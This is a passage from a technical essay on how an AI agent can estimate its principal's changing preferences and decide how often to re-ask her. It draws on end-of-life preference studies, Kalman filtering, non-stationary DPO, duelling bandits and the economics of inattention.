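Kovacs and colleagues also tested how often to ask by randomly assigning 1,108 users to see the question on every visit, half of visits, a quarter of visits or never, and following them for up to 528 days. Users asked on a quarter of visits abandoned the extension at a rate 22% lower than those asked on every visit (95% confidence interval 8 to 34%). The rate for users who were never asked was not clearly different from the rate for those asked on every visit. The question took a median of 1.55 seconds to answer, so the time it takes is a poor measure of how much it annoys people. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that an occasional question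 reminds people that the extension is there and gives them a sense of control.

In a further study, 644 users could also choose to have the extension ask again on the next visit, or after an hour, a day or a week. They most often chose no intervention for the current visit and to be asked again on the next one. They seemed to expect to return to a harder level soon, but people who repeatedly chose no intervention only occasionally returned to one. Kovacs and colleagues consider several explanations, including that users didn't want to feel they had given up. A principal's own estimate of how long her answer will last is therefore worth recording, but it can't replace a measured rate.

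### Treatment wishes near the end of life

Doctors face a problem similar to the agent's. A patient may record her treatment wishes while she can still decide, and her doctors may act on that record much later, when she can no longer speak for herself. Researchers have therefore spent decades testing whether these wishes last.

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 articles that reported a rate of stability or gave enough data to calculate one. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients, and the results were less reassuring. In 10 of those studies, more than half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once.

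The two reviews cover different patients and different wishes, so they don't show that people have become less consistent. They also count change differently. Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable if her wishes change at any point in the study, so each further interview gives her another chance to be counted. Among the 15 studies they rated as good, the share of patients whose wishes changed was 7 percentage points higher for each additional assessment.

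Noise alone could produce that pattern. Suppose a patient's wishes never change, but each answer has a 10% chance of misreporting them. She would still count as unstable if her answers were not all the same, and the chance of that is 18% with two interviews, 34% with four and 52% with seven, the largest number in any of the studies.

Murali and colleagues instead favour the explanation that patients' wishes really do fluctuate and frequent interviews catch more of the changes. They point to studies that link changes in preferences to patients' health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis. Their analysis found no significant effect of the time between assessments, but the estimate was an increase of 5 percentage points for each extra month, with a confidence interval from −1 to 11, so the result is compatible with both noise and rapid drift. Murali and colleagues call the analysis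 exploratory because it includes so few studies.

Both problems would be smaller if researchers reported how much each pair of interviews disagreed and how much time passed between them. They could then use the formula to separate the disagreement that grows with time from the disagreement that doesn't.

The medical studies also show that some of a person's wishes can change faster than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked them to rate the importance of six aims. Only 61% gave a stable rating to extending life, while at least 80% did so for each of the others, such as being comfortable and remaining independent. Much of this change is not visible in the figures for the whole group. The share who rated extending life as important was 43% at the start, 32% at 12 weeks and 39% at 24 weeks, so comparing only the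 first and last figures would suggest that hardly anyone had changed.

Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive one. A principal's refusals might similarly last longer than her permissions, but an agent would need its own data to know.

### Applying the evidence to one principal

A rate that is accurate for a group can be wrong for almost everyone in it. The same-day and six-month disagreement rates from the earlier calculation, 9.5% and 18.1%, would result if everyone had a λ of 0.02 a month. They would also result if three quarters of people never changed their minds and the rest had a λ of 0.16 a month. In that case, the chance of a reversal after six months would be zero for most people and 43% for the rest, instead of 10.7% for everyone.

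Asking the questions again after two years would help show which is true. If everyone had the same rate, 34.5% of the answers would then differ from the originals. In the mixed group, only 19.6% would, because the people who change their minds would already have had close to a 50% chance of giving a different answer at six months. A study with only two gaps doesn't allow this comparison.

It is also unclear how well hypothetical choices predict real ones. Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently from people with no stake in the decision. Real choices could be more stable because people think harder about them, or less stable because temptation or illness affects them more. HabitLab users repeated their choices more consistently than participants did on the close kidney decisions, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to show whether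 real choices are more stable.

None of these studies measured how long people's instructions to an AI agent last. An office lease is unlike a kidney allocation or a browser setting, and the 0.02 a month used here remains an assumption. Medicine has a longer record of research, but even there, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) say in *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time* that current evidence doesn't make clear how often to review a patient's recorded wishes.

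An agent can learn something from its own records, but a single principal provides little data. Suppose she answers ten old questions again after six months and gives the same ten answers. Assume that she never misspeaks and that each wish changes independently. Even if each wish had a 26% chance of reversing in that time, she would still give the same ten answers one time in twenty. The agent therefore can't confidently rule out a λ as high as 0.06 a month, three times the assumed rate. The agent would learn even less about λ from her ten answers if her wishes tend to change together, as they would if she moved from pursuing growth to cutting costs.

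## Weighing old answers against new ones

An agent may have several answers that its principal gave in different months, some of which conflict, and it has to use them to estimate what she wants now. This is the problem of nonstationary reward learning, which means learning a reward function from answers or behaviour while that function changes. Each old answer helps average out her mistakes, but it may also reflect a wish she no longer has.

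Suppose the agent asks every month how far site A is ahead of site B, and records the lead in units of ten points. Each reply misses her true lead by a random error with variance 1. From one month to the next, the true lead takes a random step with variance 0.25. In points, the typical error is 10 and the typical monthly step is 5. If the agent averages the last n replies, its error has variance

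1/n + 0.25 × (n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n)

The first term comes from noise and shrinks as n grows. The second comes from drift and increases with n. The total is 1.00 for the latest reply alone, 0.47 for the last four and 0.96 for the last twelve, so using a full year of answers is hardly better than using only the latest.

### Four ways to combine answers

A sliding window keeps the most recent answers, weighs them equally and ignores the rest. In this example the best window holds four answers. The designer has to choose only the window's length, but the cut-off is crude, because a three-month-old answer counts as much as today's and is ignored a month later.

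Exponential discounting instead gives answers gradually less weight as they age. An answer that is i months old gets the weight (1 − γ)γ^i, so the weights shrink more slowly when γ is closer to 1. The best γ here is 0.61, which reduces the error variance to 0.39, lower than any window achieves. The agent doesn't need to store her answers, because it gets the same result by moving its estimate 39% of the way towards each new one. The constant step size in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* works on the same principle.

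A Bayesian filter keeps track of how uncertain it is. For a random walk it takes the form of the Kalman filter, a standard tool in engineering, which stores an estimate and a variance. Each month the agent takes three steps:

1. It adds 0.25 to the variance, because her lead may have moved.
2. It divides the new variance by itself plus 1, the variance of the noise. The result, k, is the weight on the new answer.
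3. It moves the estimate by k times the gap between the answer and the estimate, and multiplies the variance by 1 − k.

After the first answer the variance is 1. It rises to 1.25 before the second answer, which therefore gets a weight of 1.25/2.25, or 0.56. The next two answers get 0.45 and 0.41 as they arrive, and k soon settles at 0.39. From then on, the newest answer has a weight of 0.39, the one before it 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.24, and the one before that 0.15. If the estimate was 10 points in favour of A and she now puts B ahead by 5, the agent closes 39% of the 15-point gap and still favours A by about 4.

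Those are exactly the weights that discounting gives with γ = 0.61, so the two methods agree as long as she answers every month, but they differ after a gap. Six months without an answer raise the filter's variance from 0.39 to 1.89, so her next answer gets a weight of 0.65. An agent that discounted by the number of answers would still give it a weight of 0.39, which is too low, while one that discounted by months would give it 0.88, which is too high.

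This method has the smallest possible error variance if her lead really follows this random walk and the agent knows both variances. In practice it will know the drift only roughly, because rates of change are hard to measure. Fortunately, a fourfold mistake in the drift variance, in either direction, makes the error variance only about a quarter to a third larger than the best possible. If the agent assumes 0.25 and the true drift variance is 1, its error variance is 0.83 instead of 0.62. If the true figure is 0.0625, it gets 0.28 instead of 0.22. The increase is proportionally larger if her wishes don't change at all. The agent's error variance then stays at 0.24 however many answers it gets, while a plain average of 20 answers would bring it down to 0.05.

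When the principal only answers "A" or "B", the filter stores a probability. It moves that probability towards 50% according to the switching rate λ and the time that has passed, then applies Bayes' rule to the new answer. In the office example, with λ = 0.02 a month, the agent is still 84% sure of A by July. If she now says "B", the probability of B rises to 63% and the agent switches to B, whereas the static agent would still sign for A. The agent would switch for any λ above about 0.006 a month, so this result depends little on the exact rate.

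The filter also limits how much confidence a long run of identical answers can build up. After a year of monthly "A"s, two "B"s in a row switch its estimate to B. An agent that gave every answer equal weight would need 13 "B"s to switch.

The fourth method, change detection, assumes that wishes stay fixed for long periods and then jump. The agent keeps a plain average of the answers and discards earlier ones if recent ones differ too much from them. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) describes a detector by Yu and colleagues that looks for a shift in the mean within a window. Its losses grow in proportion to the number of changes.

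Suppose the agent compares the average of her last four answers with the average of the twelve before them. It sets the threshold at a difference of about 15 points, which in this example gives a false alarm in 1% of tests when nothing has changed. If her preference has jumped from 10 points for A to 10 points for B, the test detects the change 81% of the time. With only two answers since the jump, a test with the same false-alarm rate detects it 52% of the time. The method is poor at detecting gradual change. If her preference for A falls by one point a month over the sixteen months, the first test has only a 12% chance of detecting it.

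### One reversal, and a return

Which method suits a principal depends on how her preferences change. Suppose she prefers A by 10 points for a year, then switches to preferring B by 10 points and never changes again. The table gives the chance that the agent still favours A after each monthly answer following the switch.

| Answers since the reversal | All answers equal | Window of four | Discounting, γ = 0.61 | Reset at the reversal |
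|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 84% | 67% | 16% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 50% | 30% | 8% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 16% | 13% | 4% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 7% | 2.3% |
| 12 | 50% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 0.03% |

The last column assumes that the agent knows at once that she has changed her mind. A real detector would do worse in the first few months, for the reasons just given. Once it has detected the change, it has a lasting advantage, because its average keeps improving while the window and the discounted average keep discarding good answers. For a principal who reverses once and doesn't change again, change detection is the best of the four methods in the long run. Discounting is safer soon after the reversal if the agent has no sign that it has happened.

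Now suppose she returns to A after only two months with B. The window of four holds two answers of each kind for three months in a row, so the agent chooses between the sites at random in those months, even though she wants A again in two of them. Over her two months with B and the four after them, the window favours the wrong site for 2.5 months on average. An agent that weighs all answers equally is wrong for only 2.0, because it favours A throughout. Discounting is best, at about 1.6. If she stays with B for four months before returning, weighing all answers equally becomes the worst method, at 4.0 wrong months out of eight, compared with 3.0 for the window and 2.1 for discounting.

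A reset causes a different loss. When she goes back to A, the agent has thrown away twelve answers that are correct again, and it has to start over from one. It can avoid this loss by filing old answers by mode, as Bıyık's model allows. (Which questions to ask after a change is a matter for a later section.)

### Training on dated preferences

Developers of language models face the same trade-off on a much larger scale. They train models on thousands of human judgements about which of two responses is better, which they may collect over a long period. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO does not use the date of a judgement, so if preferences have changed, it treats the conflict between old and new judgements as noise.

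Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add exponential discounting. Their method, Non-Stationary DPO, first appeared in 2024. It begins with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards, and lets those rewards depend on time:

P(a preferred to a′ at time t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t))

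Here x is the prompt, a and a′ are the responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reward advantage of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and an advantage of 2 gives 88%.

The developer wants the reward function at the present time, T. As in ordinary DPO, no separate reward model is necessary, because the language model itself implies one. If π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives response a, and π₀(a|x) is the same probability before training, the implied reward is τ log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)], plus a term that is the same for both responses and cancels out. The constant τ controls how far the model may move from where it started. Write h for the implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Training minimises

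Σ −γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(h)

over all the judgements, where t is the time of each one. Without the factor γ^(T − t − 1), this is ordinary DPO. A judgement that the model currently gets wrong produces a larger adjustment than one it gets right, and the factor scales down the adjustment if the judgement is old. With γ = 0.95, which Son and colleagues use in two of their experiments, a judgement loses half its weight about every 13.5 time steps. In a dataset of 100 steps, the oldest judgements have 0.6% of the weight of the newest, and the whole dataset carries as much weight as 20 steps of fresh judgements.

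The theory shows how the discount should depend on the drift. Let B be an upper limit on the total distance that the true parameters move over the whole period, and d the number of parameters. Son and colleagues set

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

and prove that the expected loss in reward, compared with the best model for the present, is at most of order d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4), where n is the number of judgements and logarithmic factors are left out. The proof splits the error into a learning part, which comes from having limited data, and a tracking part, which comes from drift. These are the two terms in the formula for averaging n replies, in a more general form.

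To halve this bound, a developer needs 16 times as many judgements, compared with four times as many under the usual bounds for a fixed reward. The result covers only a simple class of models in which the log-probabilities are linear in the parameters. It also requires a minimum number of judgements at every time step and assumes that the developer knows B. If preferences drift at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to the length of the record. B^(1/2) then grows faster than n^(−1/4) shrinks, so the guarantee gets weaker as the record gets longer. The guarantee improves with more data only if the total drift grows more slowly than √n.

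In a small synthetic test, preferences stayed fixed for the first third of 100 time steps, rotated gradually during the second third and stayed fixed for the last. Non-Stationary DPO predicted more than 80% of new preferences correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, a range that includes the formula's recommended value for this case, about 0.94. A sliding window eventually did as well if it covered exactly the last 33 steps, though it needed more training. Longer windows included conflicting judgements and were less accurate.

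The main experiments used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, and simulated the drift. In the first, answers to opinion questions moved gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-Stationary DPO scored above 60%, while the methods that ignore time scored around 55%. Adding the time step to each prompt, which could in principle let ordinary DPO learn the trend, made no meaningful difference. In the second experiment, an automatic judge labelled the early pairs and a different judge labelled the later ones. In the third, the labels first rewarded helpfulness and later safety. Non-Stationary DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points when the switch was late and affected most of the pairs, and by more than 10 when the third experiment's change was gradual. It did about as well as ordinary DPO when there was no change,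 or when the second experiment's change affected no more than 70% of pairs.

The results are good evidence that ignoring the dates of judgements in training does harm when many of them are out of date, and that discounting old ones does little harm when few are. They are weaker evidence that a developer would get the same gains in practice, partly because no person in these experiments changed her mind. In the helpfulness-to-safety experiments with a sudden switch, Son and colleagues also calculated γ from the time of the switch. Their formula gives 0.91 for a switch at step 50 and 0.77 for one at step 80. A developer who doesn't know when preferences changed can't do this. The model also stays fixed after training while its users continue to change, so discounting makes it up to date only on the day training ends.

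In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a person scores an agent's behaviour continuously while watching it. Her standards may shift, so that an early 7 means something different from a later 7. The method therefore compares scores only within windows of ten items, which cover five seconds and yield 45 pairs, and it treats differences smaller than 5% of the scale as no preference. This removes the effect of gradual changes in how she uses the scale, but it doesn't settle how to weigh two windows that disagree because she now wants something else. The office agent can do the equivalent by asking about both sites in the same conversation, instead of comparing a rating of A from January with a rating of B from July.

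### When the favourite can change

The theory of duelling bandits gives the most precise guarantees for learning from comparisons. In each round, a learner shows a person two of K options and observes only which one she prefers. For example, an agent that orders lunch for an office might offer two caterers' menus every day. If the day's best menu would be preferred to one of those two with probability 0.9, the regret for that menu is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The round's regret is the average for the two menus, so it is zero if the agent offers the best menu as both options.

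When preferences change, the relevant total is dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best option in each round. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, gave the first guarantees of this kind for general preferences. Their algorithm runs two copies of a learner, one to choose each menu. Each copy gives more weight to options that win. After every round, it adds a small share of the total weight to every option, so that no option's weight falls too low to recover when preferences change.

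If preferences change abruptly and stay fixed for S stretches, the regret after T rounds is of order √(SKT), again leaving out logarithms. With 10 caterers, 10,000 lunches and 4 stretches, that is about 630, or 0.06 a round. This omits constant factors, so it is useful for seeing how regret grows, not for forecasting it. The algorithm must know S in advance to achieve this bound. Otherwise the guarantee is S√(KT), which is twice as large here, and the gap widens as S grows.

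When preferences drift slightly in every round, S is as large as T and the first bound is useless. Saha and Gupta give a second bound for this case, of order V^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3), where V adds up the largest change in any win probability from each round to the next. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on either rate in general. Under both bounds, a learner's average regret can fall towards zero when changes are rare or small. If a principal keeps changing at a constant rate, S and V grow in proportion to T and the average regret may not fall at all.

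Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) later achieved near-optimal regret in *ANACONDA* without needing to know how often preferences change. They count only the changes that produce a new winner, so a swap between the third- and fourth-ranked caterers no longer counts.

Counting only changes that do real damage would be better still. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, study "significant" shifts, which occur only once every option has built up substantial regret over some period. They show that a learner can achieve regret of order √(KLT), where L is one plus the number of significant shifts, without knowing L, if preferences satisfy two conditions at all times. Suppose the principal ranks A above B and B above C. First, A must beat C at least as clearly as A beats B and as B beats C. Second, A's margin over C must not exceed the sum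 of the other two margins. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, so the guarantee applies to an agent whose principal answers according to that model.

Without these conditions the goal is impossible. Suppose a coin toss decides the principal's mood each day. In one mood she always prefers A to C, and in the other she always prefers C to A. In both, B is almost tied with each of the others. B is always a safe choice, with almost no regret, while A and C are each badly wrong half the time. But whichever pair the agent offers, she picks each option half the time on average, so her answers contain no information about which option is safe. Suk and Agarwal show that for any algorithm there is a case like this, with three options and no significant shifts, in which its regret is at least T/8. More comparisons don't help, so the agent would have to ask a different type of question,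 such as which option she could always live with.

Other work changes what counts as the best option or what a choice affects. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) ranks options by their average chance of beating the others, which gives a ranking even when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It reports an optimal bound for changing preferences and, unlike an earlier result, doesn't need to know how much they change. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) let the pair of options offered affect the next situation, as when a recommendation changes what a user looks at afterwards. With H steps per episode, this effect multiplies the main term of the regret by H^(1/3), so eight steps double it.

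### Inferring changing wishes from behaviour

An agent may have few answers but a long record of what its principal did. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, infer rewards that vary over time from such records. They assume that the reward for being in state s at time t is a mixture of a few fixed "goal maps":

r(s, t) = Σ α(k, t) · u(k, s)

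The map u(k, ·) gives the reward of every state under goal k, and the weight α(k, t) is how much that goal matters at time t. Each weight follows a random walk, as the principal's lead for A did earlier, which keeps the inferred wishes from changing sharply to fit every odd action. The method alternates between finding the maps that best explain the observed actions, with the weights held fixed, and finding the best weights, with the maps held fixed.

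Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to mice exploring a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. For thirsty mice, it found one map that rewarded reaching the water and another that rewarded going home. The water was worth more at the start of a trip, and home became worth more after about six seconds. The model predicted held-out trips much better than methods that assume a fixed reward.

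To do this, the method needs to pool over a hundred trips. Each weight depends on the time since the trip began, and the researchers first selected about 200 trips with a similar course, so the method learns a pattern that repeats on every trip. Applied to the office principal, it might find that she cares about cost in the morning and comfort by late afternoon, but it isn't designed to find that she changed her mind once, in May. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives a general reason why such a change is hard to detect. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when the reward is fixed, and if it varies, that ambiguity can arise again at every time step.

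Some researchers doubt that smooth weights are right for animals, which seem to switch between distinct strategies. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) uses discrete goals for this reason, and the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* adds a small neural network that can store information about what led up to a switch. Its simulated test case is a traveller on a grid who becomes more likely to give up each time she hits a barrier. The model recovered both of her goals. A method that ignored the switches and assumed a single fixed reward had a slightly lower error on her main goal (2.1 against the model's 2.4) but a higher error on the goal she turned to after giving up (6.7 against 5.6).

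Both approaches use what happened after a given moment to infer what someone wanted at that moment, but an agent that has to act in July has no behaviour from August to use. The neural-network model doesn't yet run in real time. A preliminary variant designed to make that possible predicted behaviour about as well, but its reward maps were harder to interpret.

### Average error and a single commitment

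All these methods are designed to keep the average error low over many months, judgements or lunches. If an agent with γ = 0.61 spends ten years tracking the principal who reverses once, it favours the right site in about 97% of months. But in the month after her reversal, it has a 67% chance of favouring the wrong site, even with a fresh answer. If the lease falls due that month, the agent's expected loss is 67 of the 100 points at stake, and its good record in the other 119 months does not reduce that loss.

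The regret bounds have the same limitation. They cap total regret over T rounds but don't restrict which rounds it falls in, so they guarantee almost nothing about a decision that comes up once. They also measure each mistake by how often the better option would have won a comparison, so a bad lunch can count as much as a bad lease. The algorithms behind them keep trying options that currently look inferior in case tastes have changed, which is reasonable when ordering lunch but not when signing a ten-year lease.

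An agent may also be more likely to commit in months when the principal's wishes change. A final offer from the landlord, a new budget or the loss of a client can bring the signing forward and change what the principal wants at the same time. Errors about the principal's wishes may therefore be most common when they do the most harm.

When the agent makes a commitment, it needs to know the chance that its estimate is wrong that day. The filter gives this chance if its model of drift is right. Suppose the filter has been receiving monthly answers and estimates that the principal favours A by 10 points. Just after the latest answer, there is a 5.5% chance that she really prefers B. If she says nothing for the next six months, the estimate stays at 10 points, but the chance rises to 23%. A window or a discounted average would report the same 10 points on both days, without showing that the estimate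 had become less reliable.

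## Setting a routine interval for asking

The examples so far had the agent ask every month, without explaining why a month is better than a week or a year. Suppose the agent also orders the firm's lunches every week, following preferences the principal gave once. No single order matters much, and the agent can change the next one, so it has no large decision to prepare for and only has to decide how often to check that her preferences still hold. A commitment such as the office lease needs a different calculation, which the next section covers.

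### The square-root rule

Asking too often wastes her time, but if the agent asks too rarely, it orders lunches she no longer wants. We can compare the two losses by assuming that each question loses the agent c points and that her answer is accurate when she gives it. When the answer is *a* months old, the agent is losing κa points a month, where κ measures how fast that rate grows.

If the agent asks every τ months, the loss from one answer is the area of a triangle with base τ and height κτ, which is κτ²/2. Adding the cost of the question and dividing by τ gives the average loss per month:

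c/τ + κτ/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

τ = √(2c/κ)

With c = 2 and κ = 0.25, the best interval is four months. The agent then loses half a point a month by asking and another half point by relying on old answers.

Small mistakes in the interval do little harm. If the agent asks every two months or every eight, its total loss is 1.25 points a month instead of 1. A designer who misjudges κ by a factor of four gets the interval wrong by only a factor of two. If she has only a range of possible values for κ, she should use their average, since the expected loss at any given interval depends on κ only through its average.

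The switching model gives one way to find κ. Suppose the principal's wish flips at a rate λ of 0.02 a month, and the wrong lunches lose 12.5 points a month. At first, the chance that her answer is out of date grows by about 0.02 a month, so κ = 0.02 × 12.5 = 0.25. That chance levels off at 50%, so the exact best interval is 4.2 months, slightly longer than the one calculated from κ.

Response noise also lengthens the interval, because less reliable answers are worth less. If her answers are wrong 10% of the time and the agent follows only the latest one, κ falls by a fifth and the square-root rule gives an interval of 4.5 months.

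The square-root rule can fail badly when wishes change quickly. Let L be the number of points a month that the agent loses by following the wrong one of two equally likely wishes. The advantage of an accurate answer over a guess shrinks at the rate 2λ, so even if the agent relies on the answer forever, it gains no more than L/(4λ) in total. Suppose the principal changes her mind about desserts 0.5 times a month on average, and the agent loses 3 points a month by choosing the wrong dessert. An answer is then worth at most 1.5 points, so the agent shouldn't ask if it loses 2 points by asking. Under the rule, however, it would ask every 1.6 months. A designer should therefore check that L/(4λ) is greater than c before using the rule.

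Most agents rely on many answers at once, and checking them together can reduce the total loss. Suppose the agent relies on ten lunch preferences, each with κ = 0.25, and loses 2 points per question, 1.5 of them from interrupting the principal. If it asks about each one separately every four months, it interrupts her 2.5 times a month and loses a total of 10 points a month. If it instead reviews all ten in one sitting, it loses 6.5 points per review and the combined κ is 2.5. The best interval is then 2.3 months, and the total loss falls to 5.7 points a month. She answers more questions than before, but the agent interrupts her less than once every two months.

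### Firms that pay to look

Economists use the same reasoning to explain why firms respond slowly to news. In the model in *Inattentive Producers* (Reis, 2005), a producer has to pay to gather information about costs and demand, interpret it and work out a new plan, so she plans only occasionally and ignores the news in between. Reis shows that the best interval between plans is approximately √(2K/G′), where K is the cost of planning and G′ is the rate at which the losses from an outdated plan start to grow. This is the square-root rule, with K in place of c and G′ in place of κ.

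Reis points out that very small costs can justify long gaps between updates. A slightly wrong price hardly reduces profits, so a slightly outdated plan does little harm. In the lunch example, if each question took off 0.02 points instead of 2, a hundredfold drop, the best interval would shrink only tenfold, from four months to 12 days. Even an agent whose questions take a second to answer shouldn't ask before every weekly order.

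Answering a question also takes the principal longer than reading it. Reis cites a large American manufacturer whose costs of setting prices were 1.2% of its revenue and 20% of its net margin. He argues that a producer who gets some information for free, such as the day's sales, still has to work out what it implies. Likewise, the principal can say "same as before" in a moment, but she may need longer to consider whether she still wants the same thing.

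Reis's producer chooses a path of prices for the coming period, so her plan can include a holiday discount. An agent can likewise ask its principal for instructions that vary over time. If the principal wants salads in summer and soup in winter, the agent can ask about both seasons at once and switch when the season changes. Only unpredictable changes then count towards κ.

*Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) adds the cost of acting on what the firm finds. In the model, a firm's best price follows a random walk with variance σ² per unit of time, and the firm loses money at a rate of B times the squared gap between its actual price and the best one. The average squared gap at age *a* is σ²a, so κ = Bσ². If checking is the only cost, the firm checks at equal intervals that follow the square-root rule.

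If changing the price also has a cost, the firm leaves it alone when the gap is small. It then checks again sooner than usual, because the gap may soon be large enough to need correcting. For small costs and no inflation, the time to the next check is approximately

τ* − (gap/σ)²

where τ* is the interval after a price change. Suppose that the agent has a contract with a caterer, that τ* is six months, and that the principal's preferred budget typically moves by 50p a head in a month. She now wants to spend £1 a head more than the contract provides, which is too little to justify renegotiating. The agent should ask again after two months, because the formula subtracts four months, the time in which typical drift would cover £1.

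Alvarez and colleagues cite surveys showing that firms in the euro area review their prices more often than they change them, as the model predicts. In the version published in 2011, they add that a firm may rarely check its prices because changing them is expensive, even if checking is cheap. Similarly, an agent that has signed a year's contract with a caterer has little reason to ask about lunch every month, even if the principal can answer quickly.

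Both models assume that checking reveals the truth. They also describe a firm studying its market, so they support the form of the rule but don't give values of c or κ for a person answering an AI agent.

### Questions about a rule that keeps moving

A principal's wishes often amount to a rule that the agent must apply to new cases. Suppose the agent sorts supplier emails into those the principal would want to see and those she wouldn't. Each email has d features, such as the price on offer or the length of the contract. Her rule gives each feature a weight, and she wants to see the email if the weighted total is positive. Such a rule is called a linear separator.

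*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies how well a learner can follow a rule like this while it changes. After each guess, the learner may ask for the right answer. The rule can change from one email to the next, but the old and new versions give different answers on at most a fraction Δ of emails.

Their algorithm relearns the rule in batches whose length is of order √(d/Δ) emails. In each batch it takes three steps:

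1. It asks about every email for a while to get a rough version of the rule.
2. It then asks only about emails close to the boundary between "show" and "don't show", and it narrows this band as its estimate improves.
3. It uses the finished rule to sort the next batch while it learns a new one.

Relearning takes on the order of d questions, so spreading them over the batch gives a query rate of order √(dΔ) per email. The rule goes out of date by at most Δ with each email, which gives an error rate of the same order. Both results omit logarithmic factors and assume that the principal never misreports and that the emails' features are spread uniformly in every direction. As in the lunch example, longer batches reduce the number of questions but make the agent rely on an older rule.

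With ten features and Δ = 0.0001, √(dΔ) is about 0.03, or three emails in a hundred. If her rule changed 100 times more slowly, this figure would fall to three in a thousand. These numbers only illustrate how the rates scale, because the logarithmic factor alone would multiply the first query rate by 18, and the constants in the proof are even larger. With ten features, these constants make the error guarantee empty unless Δ is below roughly one in a hundred billion.

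The results are upper bounds, so they show that this many questions are enough, but the agent may need fewer. If the principal's rule were fixed, the agent could ask less and less as it learned. With steady drift, the algorithm has to relearn the rule in every batch, so the query rate in the guarantee stays the same for as long as the agent works for her.

For rules with two features, Hanneke and colleagues prove that even a learner that sees the right answer every time can guarantee that its average error rate falls towards zero only if the average drift does too. They also cite an earlier proof that, in the worst case, no method can achieve an error rate of a lower order than √(dΔ). The agent therefore can't rely indefinitely on a questionnaire the principal fills in on the first day, however thorough it is.

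Sudden reversals are less of a problem for this algorithm, because each batch starts afresh. Hanneke and colleagues note that a reversal adds at most roughly one batch's worth of mistakes, again ignoring logarithms. They also describe a method that doesn't need an estimate of Δ, the rate at which the rule changes. It uses the longest recent period that a single rule can explain with few mistakes. However, the method needs the right answer for every email, so it doesn't save the principal any questions.

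### Paying once for an answer the agent uses many times

The square-root rule assumes that the agent uses an answer continuously. Many preferences matter only occasionally, such as which seat to book on a flight. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, propose a way to value these questions, which they call Active Preference Acquisition. They define the value of asking about a missing preference m as

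Σ ΔU(k, m) − C(m)

Here ΔU(k, m) is the expected improvement in task k from knowing m, and the sum is over all future tasks. C(m) combines the effort of answering with the risk of disclosing something private.

In their example, asking a question carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer improves each task that uses it by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current task never asks, because it would lose a net 0.10. Over four uses, the answer gains 0.20, so asking once is worthwhile. The expected value of information described earlier omits these later gains whenever a designer applies it to one task at a time.

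To estimate the value of asking, a small language model selects up to ten missing preferences and predicts which types of task the user will bring. The agent then works through sample tasks with and without each answer to see how much the answer improves its choices. It asks the questions with the greatest net value for their cost, up to a spending limit for each interaction.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ActiveWebPref, a benchmark of simulated users who need help with travel, dining, shopping, scheduling and work events. Each user has 27 attributes, about half of them hidden at the start, and each task has a score between 0 and 1. The table shows the average results for 180 users over ten tasks.

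| Method | Questions asked | Total score after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.289 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 4.918 |
| Value the current task only | 2.0 | 6.664 |
| Active Preference Acquisition | 3.7 | 6.755 |
| Reference method that knows the hidden answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.058 |

Active Preference Acquisition has a small advantage over the method that values only the current task, but it isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06). Reuse matters more over a longer period. With 20 tasks, 34% of the missing preferences that were worth asking about were worth it only because the answers would be used repeatedly. Active Preference Acquisition obtained 80% of these, while the other method obtained 5%. Among the 120 users who had such preferences, Active Preference Acquisition scored 0.263 higher after deductions for asking, a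 statistically significant difference.

The method still asks too many questions. The reference method scored higher while obtaining only 45% of the same preferences. Forecasting future tasks didn't help either, since assuming that every type of task was equally likely gave almost the same score (6.760). The poor result for asking everything depends on the penalties that Wang and colleagues assigned for asking, so it doesn't measure how much real users would mind.

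The simulated users also never change their minds. The language model labels preferences as more or less stable, but this label doesn't affect the estimated value of an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that answers may become stale. As an illustration, suppose the seat preference loses 20% of its validity between uses. The four uses then gain

0.05 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) = 0.148

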